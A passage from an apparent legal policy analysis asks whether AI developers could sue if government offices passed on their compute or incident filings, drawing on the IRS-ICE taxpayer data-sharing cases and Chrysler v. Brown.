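The tax plaintiffs won because section 6103 sets exact conditions, and a judge could see that the IRS had not met them. If New York's office sent every incident report it held to an immigration, tax or export-control agency, a court would have trouble finding a condition the office had broken.

Plaintiffs also need standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In the case about the agreement, one advocacy group had members with deportation orders who had filed tax returns, and the risk that ICE would find them was enough for standing. The group did not have to name them at that early stage, but would have to later. In the other Washington case, the plaintiffs were a nonprofit that advises taxpayers, a small-business association and two unions. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE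 Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reported the IRS's argument that the nonprofit had not shown damage to its core activities. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported that the appeals court found the coalition had standing.

An AI developer should find this easier in one respect, because it has a direct interest in its own filing and could point to a lost trade secret or a likely penalty. An industry association might sue for its members, but there are so few frontier developers that a judge or reporter could quickly guess which one had complained.

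A developer would have difficulty finding a law to sue under. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act but can ask a court to review a federal agency's decision to release their information. That review generally covers only final agency actions. The ICE agreement did not count as a final action, but the matching procedure did. One official emailing a chip count to another might not count. A company in California or New York would have to rely on state law, and no AI law gives it anything comparable to the $1,000 available to taxpayers.

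A developer would also have to learn that its compute file had been transferred before it could sue. The tax case began with news reports about a plan that affected hundreds of thousands of people, and IRS employees had reason to talk about it. The transfer of one company's file would probably attract no attention. Even a developer that heard about it might hesitate to sue a government that approves its chip exports and can delay its next model.

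The people named in a company's filings, such as security staff, private investors and employees who report safety concerns, resemble the taxpayers more than the company does. If an agency misused their details, they could show a personal injury. But the company would usually have filed those details, and they might not know that the government had a record of them.
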